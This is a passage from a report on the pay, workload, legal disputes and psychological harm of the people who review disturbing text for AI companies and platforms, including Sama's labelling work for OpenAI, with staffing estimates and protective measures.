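An older contract is a more detailed example of the problems outsourcing can cause. In November 2021, a year before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm with an office in Nairobi. Some passages described child sexual abuse, murder or suicide in graphic detail. Sama's workers labelled them so that OpenAI could build a classifier to filter such material out of ChatGPT's answers and training data. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on hundreds of pages of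 internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers.

The outsourced workers labelled text for ChatGPT and did not decide live cases. The passages came from the internet or from AI systems, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023). The contracts are therefore better evidence about outsourcing work on disturbing text than about judging threats.

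OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were junior labellers on a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for the explicit material and commission for accuracy and speed. Perrigo calculates that workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 but would not say which jobs paid the top rate. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour.

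The two sides disagree more sharply about the workload. Three workers said that Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. Without breaks, a labeller would have just over two minutes per passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight at 70. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Most adults need around four minutes to read 1,000 words, so anyone working at the highest pace would have had to skim the long ones.

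OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour and put the final value of the work at about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours, or some 1,300 shifts. In that time, workers would have labelled about 93,000 passages at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, or about 333,000 at the workers' figure of 250. The reported total of "tens of thousands" of passages fits Sama's figure better. But this rough calculation does not show that the workers were wrong, because several people may have labelled each passage, as is common in this work, and the target could have risen on some days.

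Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover its buildings, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not known how little of it went to the people reading the text. It told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets, and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Even if all this is true, OpenAI could have asked Sama about pay and workload. A client can put a minimum wage and a maximum number of passages into the contract, then check both against payslips and work logs.

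The workers were also poorly placed to question the rules. At first they did not know that OpenAI was the client. In March 2022 one of them was labelling a story in which a rape victim appears to begin consenting partway through. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no answer. Her question did reach the client, which many vendors' staff could not have managed, but without an answer each labeller would have had to guess.

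By then the contract was ending eight months early. Sama had begun a pilot project to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and said it cancelled all the work after OpenAI added illegal categories to its instructions. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Workers said their managers attributed the cancellation to bad publicity from a *TIME* article about Sama's work for Facebook. Three days after that article appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues the firm would wind down the OpenAI work.

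When Sama told the labellers that it no longer wanted to expose them to harmful text, they replied that the work was how they provided for their families. Most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. Cancelling a harmful contract ends the workers' exposure to the text but can also reduce or end their income. A client that wants to end such work responsibly should budget for notice pay and continued counselling.

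Sama's wages are a poor guide to what contractors earn today. The reported rate on Project Lily is more than 13 times the top of Sama's range, for reading that is mostly much milder. The jobs also differ in location and skills, so the passage of time alone can't explain the gap. The gap suggests that companies don't set pay by how disturbing the reading is.

### Courts, unions and non-disclosure agreements

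In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook. About 200 people in Nairobi were to lose their jobs. More than 180 moderators sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, in a case that tested who employs an outsourced moderator. In June 2023 a Kenyan judge found, at an interim stage, that Meta was the principal employer and Sama its agent. Meta appealed, arguing that it did not operate or employ anyone in Kenya, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal held that moderators could sue it there.

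If the client counts as the employer, it can be liable for unfair dismissals and for injuries caused by the work. Outsourcing may still save the client money, but it no longer shifts the responsibility to the vendor. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company whose vendor reads flagged chats, particularly if the company writes the rubric, supplies the software and sets the pace of work.

The dispute continues. In November, Ngugi (2026) asked in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* who is accountable when the people who keep a global platform safe say that the work has damaged their mental health. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators are demanding 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. One of them, under the code name MAE, alleges that Meta and Sama's Kenyan company used intimidation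 and dismissed people who did not comply. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative.

Two Kenyan rulings on other kinds of work could help moderators. On 24 July 2026, the Court of Appeal held that employers cannot use repeated short-term contracts to deny people the rights of permanent staff (Kamau, 2026, *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers*). The case concerned a county government, but it could also matter to vendors that keep renewing short contracts. Another court confirmed that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*).

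Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the Kenyan government has in effect taken Meta's side in a separate case because it wants outsourcing jobs. That also gives it a reason to be less helpful to moderators, since a client that dislikes a country's labour law can move the work elsewhere.

Some workers have organised across companies and borders. Former Sama workers from the OpenAI project helped start a Kenyan union, which had more than 150 members at several companies by July 2023. Some of them also petitioned parliament to regulate the AI industry and strengthen protection for its workers. In April 2025, unions from several countries formed a global alliance of content moderators in Nairobi. A union can bargain over pay, and it can also tell a client that a rule or target is failing without identifying the reviewer who noticed.

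Non-disclosure agreements make such complaints riskier. Former Facebook moderators in Tampa had to break theirs to describe their working conditions for *Bodies in Seats*, an investigation listed in Casey Newton's *Selected Work*. The four Sama workers who spoke to Perrigo did so anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. Companies have good reason to stop reviewers from repeating what users write, but much less reason to hide how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour. A fair agreement would keep users' words confidential but leave reviewers free to discuss workload, pay and bad rules, and to speak in confidence to a doctor, lawyer, union or regulator.

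### How many reviewers a queue needs

In the invented example from the first section, the software flagged 10,090 of 10 million conversations. If this happens every day and a reviewer needs six minutes per flag, the reading takes about 1,009 hours a day. A reviewer on an eight-hour shift may have five hours for reading, after breaks, notes, training and time away from disturbing material. The company would therefore need about 200 reviewers on shift each day.

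It has to employ more than that, because flags arrive seven days a week and most people work five, which brings the number to about 280. If 15% of them are missing at any time because of holidays, sickness and turnover, the number rises to about 330. At 45 minutes each, the 581 cases that go on to an investigator would occupy another 87 people a day.

Now suppose the company has only 50 reviewers on shift. They have 250 reading hours between them, so they can spend about 90 seconds on each flag, or spend six minutes on a quarter of the flags and leave the rest unread. If the unread flags stay in the queue, it grows by about 7,600 a day and passes 50,000 within a week.

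| Invented example | Flags read per day | Dangerous cases recognised, out of 90 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 reviewers, six minutes per flag | 10,090 | 81 |
| 50 reviewers, six minutes, flags in random order | 2,500 | about 20 |
| 50 reviewers, six minutes, highest scores first | 2,500 | 54, if the top quarter holds two thirds of the dangerous cases |
| 50 reviewers, 90 seconds per flag | 10,090 | 54, if skimming lowers their success rate from 90% to 60% |

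Clearly, a short-staffed company should sort the queue by the classifier's score. It is less clear whether reviewers should also skim, because that depends on how much they miss when they hurry. With these numbers, skimming everything catches more of the dangerous cases only if reviewers still recognise over 60% of them. Skimming probably also sends investigators more false alarms. A company can measure how much reviewers miss by giving them the same past cases with different time limits.

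At about 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 360 words in 90 seconds, or about 1,400 in six minutes. Allan Brooks's exchanges with ChatGPT ran to a million words, which would take one person about 70 hours, or 14 shifts, to read. Nobody will read a case like that in full, so reviewers have to search it or rely on an automatic summary. Before they dismiss it, they need to know which parts they have not seen.

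Daily averages also don't show the staff needed to cover nights, weekends and different languages. A reviewer reads for about 25 of the 168 hours in a week, so keeping one desk staffed at all times takes almost seven people. Doing this in ten languages takes about 67, even if some of those languages produce only a handful of flags. The case for using vendors is strongest for this kind of coverage. The alternative is to combine machine translation with on-call employees who speak the language, which is cheaper but slower and more prone to error.

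Small teams also build up delays sooner than large ones. Let ρ be the share of reading time for which a lone reviewer is busy. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait before the reviewer opens a case at

ρ / (1 − ρ) × the average time per case.

If each case takes six minutes and a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a new case waits 24 minutes on average. At 95%, the wait is almost two hours. OpenAI aims to review its trusted-contact cases in under an hour, so a lone night reviewer for, say, Portuguese would need plenty of spare time to meet that target. Managers may be tempted to cut reviewers they see idle, even though fast responses depend on that spare time. A five-day rota would also cause weekend delays like the one before Anthropic reported the threat against its chief executive, though a lack of staff may not have caused that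 one.

For the largest companies, finding, training and keeping enough people who can do the job well is probably harder than paying them. Two hundred reviewers working eight hours a day at Project Lily's $50 an hour would cost about $29 million a year, before the vendor's fee and other overheads. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so that is about three cents per user. The real queue could be many times longer than the invented one, but the cost per user would still be small.

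A company that cannot or will not hire enough reviewers has cheaper ways to shorten the queue. It can group flags by account, so that forty flags on one person's account become a single case, which also lets the reviewer see the pattern. It can also raise the score at which the software flags a conversation. The backlog then disappears from the figures, but nobody reads some dangerous conversations that reviewers would have read before. Whoever raises this threshold should have to record the reason and estimate how many dangerous cases the company will miss.

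## What the reading does to reviewers

Many people who review disturbing material for a living report symptoms of trauma or depression. Almost all the research on them concerns social media moderators, who look at pictures and videos as well as text. Nobody appears to have published a survey of people who read flagged chatbot conversations, so companies have to judge how much of the research on moderators applies to these reviewers.

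### Kinds of psychological harm

The table lists five overlapping conditions. The descriptions mostly follow *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025), which covers 143 studies of the questionnaires that psychologists use in related occupations. The idea of moral injury comes from work with war veterans.

| Condition | What brings it on | Typical symptoms |
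|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | Actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, including repeated exposure to the details | Unwanted memories; avoidance of reminders; fear, guilt or shame; irritability, watchfulness and poor sleep |
| Secondary traumatic stress | Other people's suffering, encountered through work | Much the same as PTSD, especially intrusive thoughts and watchfulness |
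| Vicarious trauma | Long exposure to other people's trauma | A lasting change in outlook, with less trust and more fear and cynicism |
| Burnout | Chronic stress at work, with or without traumatic material | Exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of achieving little |
| Moral injury | Having taken part in a wrong, or failed to prevent one | Guilt, shame, anger, and loss of trust in oneself or an employer |

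Only PTSD is a formal psychiatric diagnosis. Under DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, television, films or pictures do not normally count as a cause unless the person sees them at work. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) points out that moderators can therefore qualify for the diagnosis.

It is not always clear whether what chat reviewers read counts as the exposure to trauma required for a PTSD diagnosis. A user's detailed account of real abuse probably would, but a threat that may be fiction might not. A reviewer who feels severe guilt after dismissing a case that ended in an attack might not qualify for the diagnosis either. An employer that helps only staff diagnosed with PTSD would leave such reviewers without help.

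### What studies of moderators have found

Early research relied heavily on interviews. For *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) interviewed moderators who handled child sexual abuse material. Some described intrusive images that returned when they were near children, and some had begun to avoid children altogether. According to Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, a 2021 review by Steiger and colleagues compared moderators with people in similar professions and collected ways to protect moderators. These interviews and comparisons can show what the harm is like, but not how many moderators suffer from it.

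In *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues (2024) measured moderators' distress with the CORE-10, ten questions about the past week. They recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 188 who completed the CORE-10, 34.6% had moderate to severe distress, and 47.6% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression.

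People traumatised by the job may have been more motivated to answer the first survey. To reduce this problem, Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. The two figures fell to 24.4% and 33.75%. The drop could mean that self-selection had inflated the first survey's figures, but the second group was also younger, newer to the job and mostly in Asia. The second survey was anonymous, but company staff sent out the link, which may have made some moderators cautious.

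Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, found much more distress among 134 current and former moderators in Africa. Their average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 in Spence and DeMarco's survey. About 55% scored above roughly 20, and 35% were in the severe range, which starts at 25.

Location alone can't explain this difference. About two thirds of the African moderators saw distressing content several times a day, while only 29% of Spence and DeMarco's group saw it daily. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through online groups for moderators, so they may also have attracted people with complaints. In interviews, some moderators said that recruiters had described the job as translation or customer service. Others had moved abroad for the job and were living there on expired work permits. One said that his heart failed him whenever he saw a police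 officer. Someone in that position could score highly on a distress questionnaire even without having seen any violent videos.

The study's text wrongly gives 47% as the share of TikTok moderators with moderate-to-severe or severe distress. That figure covers only former TikTok moderators. For current and former moderators together, the share was 38% (30 of 78), based on the study's own counts. The share for Meta was 78%, but all the Meta moderators in the study had left the job, so the comparison is weak evidence of which platform is worse to work for.

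Questionnaires can also give far higher rates of PTSD than clinicians' diagnoses do. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors. Of these, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD, and nearly half scored above the cut-off for depression. Among the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma, the figure for probable PTSD was 47.8%.

In a second study, around Seattle, trained interviewers assessed 19 moderators, along with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see distressing content. Five of the moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one.

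The interviewers found a current mood disorder in three of the moderators and in nobody from the comparison group. The paper's statement that moderators were eight times as likely to have one is based on these three cases, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly in depression, though moderators still had somewhat more symptoms of PTSD. More of the moderators had suffered major depression at some point in their lives (11 of 19, against 7 of 26), but nobody had assessed them before they took the job, so some of them may have had it before they started.

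The highest figures come from the Kenyan court case against Meta and Sama. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined 144 of the 185 former Facebook moderators in the claim. He classed 81% of those he examined, about 117 people, as having severe PTSD, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). Some coverage put the number with severe PTSD above 140, which is roughly the number he examined. Meta declined to comment on the medical reports.

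A psychiatrist's examination is normally better evidence of illness than a questionnaire, but these moderators volunteered for it while suing for damages, and Kanyanya had no comparison group. Even if none of the other 41 claimants had severe PTSD, the share would still be 63%, so the selection of volunteers from among the claimants cannot explain the result. But people who join a lawsuit over psychological harm are more likely than their colleagues to have suffered it, so the result does not show how common severe PTSD is among moderators in general.

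The harm may last. Kanyanya found many of the claimants still in "a precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. Abdelkadir and colleagues found more distress among former moderators than current ones, which they interpret as long-term trauma.

Unemployment was also linked to distress in their regression. Current moderators scored 3.7 points lower on the CORE-10 than former moderators who were out of work, and former moderators with another job scored 4.1 points lower. Those who had found other work were therefore about as distressed as those still moderating. Losing a job may have made people more distressed, or the most distressed may have been unable to find work. Surveys of current staff can understate distress because they miss anyone who became too ill to stay.

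There is much less research on people who do similar work for AI companies. Red-teamers test a model by pretending to be malicious users and trying to get harmful answers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this role-play can cause harms of its own. Reviewers don't write abuse themselves, so the argument only partly applies to them. *AURA* (2024), which covers a wider range of people who handle harmful content for AI developers, warns that the industry may neglect these workers as social media companies neglected their moderators. The Seattle study adds little evidence here, because its labellers' work was not supposed to be disturbing.

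### Does more exposure do more harm?

If the material causes the harm, people who see more of it should have more symptoms. Several surveys have found this dose-response relationship. Spence and colleagues found more distress and secondary trauma among moderators who saw distressing content every day than among those who saw it less than once a month. In Abdelkadir and colleagues' survey, scores rose by 0.9 points for each step on a seven-step scale of frequency, or about five points between rare exposure and exposure several times a day. Journalists who see traumatic events more often also have more PTSD symptoms, according to research that McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) cite in *No Evidence of Protection*.

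Scores may not rise steadily with exposure. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators with daily exposure scored about 4.5 points higher than those with weekly or monthly exposure, who scored almost the same as those with less. If this pattern holds elsewhere, giving moderators days without disturbing material would help more than trimming a few cases from each day, but no study has tested this directly.

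Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between moderators' symptoms and how many hours a day they spent on distressing content. Most spent about four hours or less, so the study provides little evidence about people who spend eight.

In the first Spence survey, exposure stopped being a significant predictor once the researchers controlled for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. They concluded that the work environment can protect moderators, which is probably true, but they also acknowledged that trouble disengaging from the work may be a symptom of distress. If so, controlling for it would make the effect of exposure look weaker than it is.

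These surveys also rely on moderators' own estimates of how often they see distressing material, and someone who is already unwell may find more of it distressing. An AI company could measure exposure better because its software can record which conversations each reviewer opened and for how long. An outside researcher could compare those records with confidential health surveys that start before the reviewers' first day.

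Findings conflict on whether reviewers fare worse the longer they do the job. Spence and colleagues found no relationship between length of service and distress, while Abdelkadir and colleagues found that longer service was associated with lower well-being. In *Awe versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had more than 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented text posts, and those who had moderated for longer had a worse experience. The people who cope worst may leave early, which would make long service look safer than it is.

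### How private conversations differ

Video probably gives people more flashbacks than text does, and chat reviewers mostly work with text. In interviews from 2022, police officers, lawyers, judges and others in criminal justice said violent video brought them emotionally closer to the events, according to BBC Science Focus' *Content moderators pay a psychological toll to keep social media clean*.

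Words can cause intrusive memories too. One of Sama's labellers told Perrigo he had recurring visions after reading a single graphic passage. Gonzalez and Matias cite a review of fifteen studies in which 45% of people who worked with refugees and other displaced people had secondary traumatic stress. Some of them relived stories they had only heard. Unlike reviewers, who see only a transcript, they had met the people who told these stories.

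Some reviewers may be more vulnerable because they picture what they read. Among the international moderators who had experienced a qualifying trauma, Gauthier and colleagues found more severe PTSD symptoms in those who often use mental images. The study did not separate text from pictures, so applying this finding to chat reviewers is an inference.

Chat reviewers also spend longer on one person. Social media moderators often have ten to thirty seconds to make a decision, according to Spence and DeMarco. A reviewer investigating a suicidal or violent user may read months of that person's most private thoughts in an afternoon. This reviewer will see fewer disturbing items in a day but may become more attached to the person who wrote them. No study has compared the effects of one long case and a hundred short ones.

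Reviewers may never learn what happened in the cases they read. Moderators in the first Spence survey who got feedback about how their work helped users were less distressed, but an AI company often has no such feedback to give. The police do not have to tell the company what they found, and a dismissed case usually produces no further information unless it ends in an attack. Reviewers may therefore hear about their worst mistakes but not about the people they helped.

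The decision is also a heavier responsibility than deciding whether to delete a post. In the invented queue from the first section, the 200 reviewers on shift miss a total of nine dangerous cases a day, so each would miss one about every 22 shifts, usually without finding out. A reviewer who knows this may reasonably worry about cases they closed weeks ago.

Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 people who worked in trust and safety, most of whom had been managers or directors at some point. They identified having responsibility but limited autonomy as one of the conditions that make the work harder. They also describe a study by Moran and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 20 professionals, some of them from AI platforms, and found that the weight of responsibility was one of their difficulties.

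The OpenAI employees who reportedly urged managers to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge account had this combination of responsibility and limited authority. Moral injury would be understandable, although nothing is publicly known about their health. A reviewer could also suffer it after a false referral, for instance after learning that an innocent man had spent weeks in custody.

### Crisis lines, emergency calls and child abuse investigations

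Crisis line workers probably do the emotional work most similar to reviewers', since they listen to one desperate person at a time and sometimes have to decide whether to send help. Unlike reviewers, they can ask the caller questions or try to calm them. Emergency dispatchers can also act while the person is still on the line, though they may not find out whether the person survived.

Gonzalez and Matias treat the inability to intervene directly as a defining feature of content review. Chat reviewers are a partial exception, because they can ban a user, alert a relative or start a referral. They still cannot speak to the user, and they may be reading a message that is several hours old. This probably makes the work more frustrating than answering a crisis line, but it also spares reviewers from hearing someone die during a call. Without a study comparing the two groups, nobody can say which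 job is more harmful.

Police who investigate online child abuse see far worse images than chat reviewers normally do, but they can also see their work lead to a child's rescue or an abuser's arrest. McDonough and colleagues summarise research in which these officers report anxiety, sadness, anger and intrusive thoughts. Spence and colleagues cite a study in which a quarter of such officers had clinical levels of depression and anxiety. They suggest that moderators may have worse symptoms because moderators see more potentially traumatic content. The comparison is rough, because police forces may screen and train people for this work, and officers may hesitate to admit symptoms.

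Reviewers of flagged AI conversations are likely to have fewer intrusive images than video moderators, and more guilt or worry about particular users. This is my best guess and too uncertain to base a staffing plan on, but it is enough to help a company decide what to ask its reviewers about. A health survey that covers only flashbacks would miss much of the guilt and worry.

### Whether distress and fatigue affect decisions

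There is little direct evidence that distressed reviewers make worse decisions, though if they do, companies have a further reason to worry about reviewers' health. The surveys of moderators measured symptoms but not the accuracy of decisions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that slower reactions could be a sign of stress, but they did not test whether stressed moderators make more mistakes.

The symptoms could plausibly lead reviewers to escalate too little or too much. Shulruff and Menking list reactions to trauma that include numbness, minimising and an inability to deal with complexity. A numb reviewer might dismiss a real threat as a joke, while an overly watchful one might mistake a crime novel for a threat. A reviewer who avoids painful reading might skim the pages that matter most. If some reviewers on a team become numb and others overly watchful, the team's total number of escalations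 could look normal while its decisions get worse.

The evidence on fatigue is stronger, but it comes from other tasks. Since the 1940s, laboratory studies have found that people who watch for rare signals, such as a blip on a radar screen, start to miss more of them within about half an hour. People who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons also miss more when weapons are rare. In the invented queue, fewer than one flag in a hundred is dangerous, so even healthy reviewers may miss some of the dangerous ones. Reading conversations is more varied than watching a radar screen, so the decline may be slower.

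Even a small decline in accuracy would be expensive. If tired reviewers in the example correctly cleared 90% of the harmless cases instead of 95%, investigators would receive about 500 more cases a day. At 45 minutes per case and five hours of reading per shift, the company would need 75 more investigators on duty.

Researchers could fairly easily measure how the reading affects reviewers' accuracy. McDonough and colleagues had 202 online workers judge 32 images in a simulated moderation task. Earlier participants had almost unanimously agreed that half of the images broke the rules. McDonough and colleagues were studying mood and unwanted memories, but a similar task could use conversations instead of images and compare reviewers' accuracy at the beginning and end of a shift.

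Separating distress from ordinary tiredness would also require asking each reviewer how they feel. Managers should not see the answers, because a reviewer who expects to lose work after admitting to nightmares will probably say everything is fine.

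## Reducing the harm to reviewers

Researchers have tested only a few ways of protecting reviewers, mostly in short experiments with images. To judge the others, managers have to rely on surveys, practice in other jobs and common sense.

### Hiring, limits and rotation

Employers can start protecting reviewers in the job advertisement, since recruiters have misled some moderators about the work. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* (2025), which draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than forty, recommends that employers advertise the work honestly and describe examples of it in job interviews. In Zevo Health's *Impact of content moderation work on cognitive and emotional wellbeing*, moderators say such examples prepared them for their first disturbing material, though Zevo sells wellbeing services. Nobody seems to have tested this in a trial, but it has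 few drawbacks beyond losing a few applicants.

Informing applicants about the harm is different from asking them to accept it. In 2020 the journalist Casey Newton reported that YouTube moderators had to sign a statement acknowledging that the job could give them PTSD, a requirement that benefits the employer more than the moderators.

Training may help too. In UNI's survey, moderators who felt adequately trained had half as many complaints about their mental health. But people who are unwell may judge their training more harshly.

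UNI proposes limiting the worst material to one hour a day and five hours a week, with no productivity targets for it. No trial supports those exact limits, though most surveys find more distress among moderators with more exposure. The same five hours could instead be worked over two days, leaving three workdays without the material, which might be better if exposure every day does the most harm.

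Limiting the time spent reading disturbing material is harder for investigators than for reviewers. Suppose that 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 flags in the invented daily queue are disturbing to read, whether or not they are dangerous. At six minutes each, these would take 100 hours to review, or half an hour for each of 200 reviewers. The investigators' 581 cases take 45 minutes each, and if all of them were disturbing, a one-hour limit would raise the number of investigators on shift from 87 to about 436. A company that can't afford this could count only the minutes spent on disturbing passages toward the limit.

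Reviewers will also ignore a limit if it costs them money. Two moderators told UNI that they could switch off the worst content, but that they then received few or no tasks and were not paid for the idle time. Others earned up to half their income from productivity bonuses.

Rotation spreads the exposure but makes less use of individual expertise. One team leader reportedly gave all the sexually explicit material to a single worker, who seemed to be the best at reviewing it. A manager of chat reviewers could easily do the same by sending all conversations with suicidal users to the reviewer who understands them best. It is better to rotate people between cases than during one, because a colleague who takes over a long case has to read what the first reviewer already read.

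### Blurring images and hiding text

Several experiments have tested whether altering images reduces the harm to moderators. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), Karunakaran and Ramakrishan showed Google's own reviewers original images on live queues for two weeks, then greyscale or blurred ones for another two. Greyscale improved the reviewers' positive mood, while blurring worsened it and irritated them. Neither reduced negative feelings.

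In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) gave online workers nine images each, either unblurred or in one of five blurred designs. A strong blur that workers could not remove lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Workers who could clear a small area by moving the mouse over it were as accurate as those who saw the originals, and about as fast. Only 18% of these workers said such a job would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw the originals. But both groups were imagining the job after trying it for about 15 minutes, and the study found no significant difference in negative emotion.

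Newer research is less encouraging. McDonough and colleagues cite work by several of the same researchers on the blur and greyscale options that Meta offers its moderators. When the team randomly assigned 309 online workers to see original, blurred or grey images, all three groups became about equally anxious and had similar numbers of unwanted memories. In a second experiment, 70% of participants chose to see the originals, most often because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose blur or greyscale generally thought it had helped, although their mood had worsened as much as everyone else's, perhaps because they imagined the missing details. Neither experiment let people uncover part of an image, so the mouse-over design could still be useful.

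McDonough and colleagues also tested whether it helps to imagine bulletproof glass in front of the screen, as guides for journalists recommend. Doing so had no detectable effect on anxiety, mood or unwanted memories.

Even a good tool won't help reviewers if performance targets discourage them from using it. Moderators told UNI that they often removed the blur because they could not label blurred images precisely enough, which lowered their performance scores.

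The closest experiment to chat review is *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), in which 80 people judged 100 written comments for hate speech in a simulated moderation task. One group saw the originals. For the others, software covered the name of the target group, softened the offensive wording, or did both and let them click to see the original. Participants who saw altered comments rated the hate as less severe, but they were no less tired or upset than those who saw the originals. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, and the two groups with softened wording caught slightly more of the hateful comments. In interviews, participants said the tool gave them time to prepare for the worst words. With about 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

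Chat reviewers would lose more useful detail from such changes than people judging hate speech would. "I'm going to shoot Anna at the station on Friday" might become "the user threatens a woman", which leaves out the means, place and day. The drop in perceived severity is also a problem if reviewers use severity to decide which cases are urgent.

Showing reviewers a summary before the full transcript would save them much of the reading in harmless cases. But the summary might not mention that the chatbot was the first to bring up a gun, or that a shooting is a scene in a novel. It would also leave out the tone, slang and repetition that help a reader recognise a joke or an obsession.

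A more cautious design would hide only the graphic passages, each behind a neutral label such as "description of injuries, 300 words, written by the chatbot". The reviewer could open any hidden passage. The chatbot's passages are the best to hide first, because the user's words usually reveal more about intent. Anyone who refers a user to the police should still read the original conversation, and a reviewer who dismisses a case should at least have read what the user wrote about a target, weapon or date. Before adopting the design, a company could give reviewers past cases with and without hidden passages and compare how many dangerous cases they miss.

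### Support and recovery

In the first Spence survey, moderators with supportive colleagues were less distressed, which is a reason to give reviewers time to talk to each other. But peer support can also do harm. BBC Science Focus describes criminal justice staff who got little professional help and relied too much on colleagues who were struggling themselves. Researchers called the result "trauma contagion". A trained facilitator can reduce this risk by asking reviewers to talk about their reactions without retelling what they read.

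Counselling has to be independent of the employer for reviewers to speak honestly. One moderator told UNI that "the therapist is only there to assess if we're still fit to work." UNI wants therapists to work outside the management structure and offer each moderator at least one 45-minute session a month during paid hours. Even with an hour of peer support, this would take only about 1% of a full-time reviewer's hours. UNI also wants a therapist available whenever moderators work, which would be expensive for a small night team unless several companies shared one.

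Therapy focused on traumatic memories has helped many people with PTSD in other groups, so giving reviewers quick access to it makes sense. It is less clear whether counselling prevents reviewers from becoming ill. McDonough and colleagues summarise a three-month resilience programme for moderators, during which burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed stable and resilience fell slightly. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the moderators would have got worse without the programme.

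UNI also recommends compulsory debriefing after reviewers see severe content, as some emergency services provide. I would leave this out, or at least make it voluntary, because trials of single debriefing sessions after accidents and other traumatic events have generally not found that they prevent PTSD. In a few trials, the people who attended did worse.

Paid breaks are easier to defend than any particular activity during them. In *Awe versus Aww*, moderators judging invented text posts saw pictures of baby animals or impressive landscapes in their breaks. The researchers concluded that accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled out most of the benefit. McDonough and colleagues describe the result more negatively, saying that the pictures increased stress and distress. By contrast, *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* found that positive videos shown between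 clips reduced negative emotions in people moderating video. Turning the disturbing clips into cartoons also helped. The text experiment is closer to chat review, so there is little reason to provide chat reviewers with such pictures.

Another measure, listed in *AURA*, is playing Tetris straight after viewing disturbing content. The idea is that a visual game competes with the images while the memory is forming. It might help reviewers who picture what they read, but it is unlikely to ease guilt much over a case they dismissed.

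Some news organisations give journalists time off after distressing assignments, and UNI says that some emergency dispatchers have no productivity targets when they return after a critical incident. An AI company could do the same after a reviewer handles a suicide or an attack. An extra half-hour of recovery every day would cut each reviewer's reading time from five hours to four and a half, so the invented queue would need about 22 more people on shift.

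Care should continue after the job ends, because some former moderators remain ill long afterwards. UNI asks for at least 24 months of care. No trial has tested this either, but the cost is modest because most former reviewers will not need treatment for the whole period. If a vendor employs the reviewers, the AI company should pay for the care in advance, since the vendor may lose the contract or close.

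### Whether AI should read first

Software already decides which conversations to flag. A company could also have an AI system read the flagged conversations and close most of the cases before any person sees them. This would spare people a lot of reading, but it could make the job worse for the remaining reviewers.

Suppose the AI closes 8,000 of the 10,000 flags in the invented queue. Most of these are easy cases, and only 200 are disturbing. People then read the other 2,000, of which 800 are disturbing. The effect on each reviewer depends on how many reviewers the company keeps.

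| Invented example | Flags people read | Disturbing flags among them | Reviewers on shift | Disturbing flags per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI first reading | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 200 | 5 |
| AI first, staff cut in line with the reading | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 40 | 20 |
| AI first, 80 reviewers kept | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 80 | 10 |
| AI first, 160 reviewers kept | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 160 | 5 |

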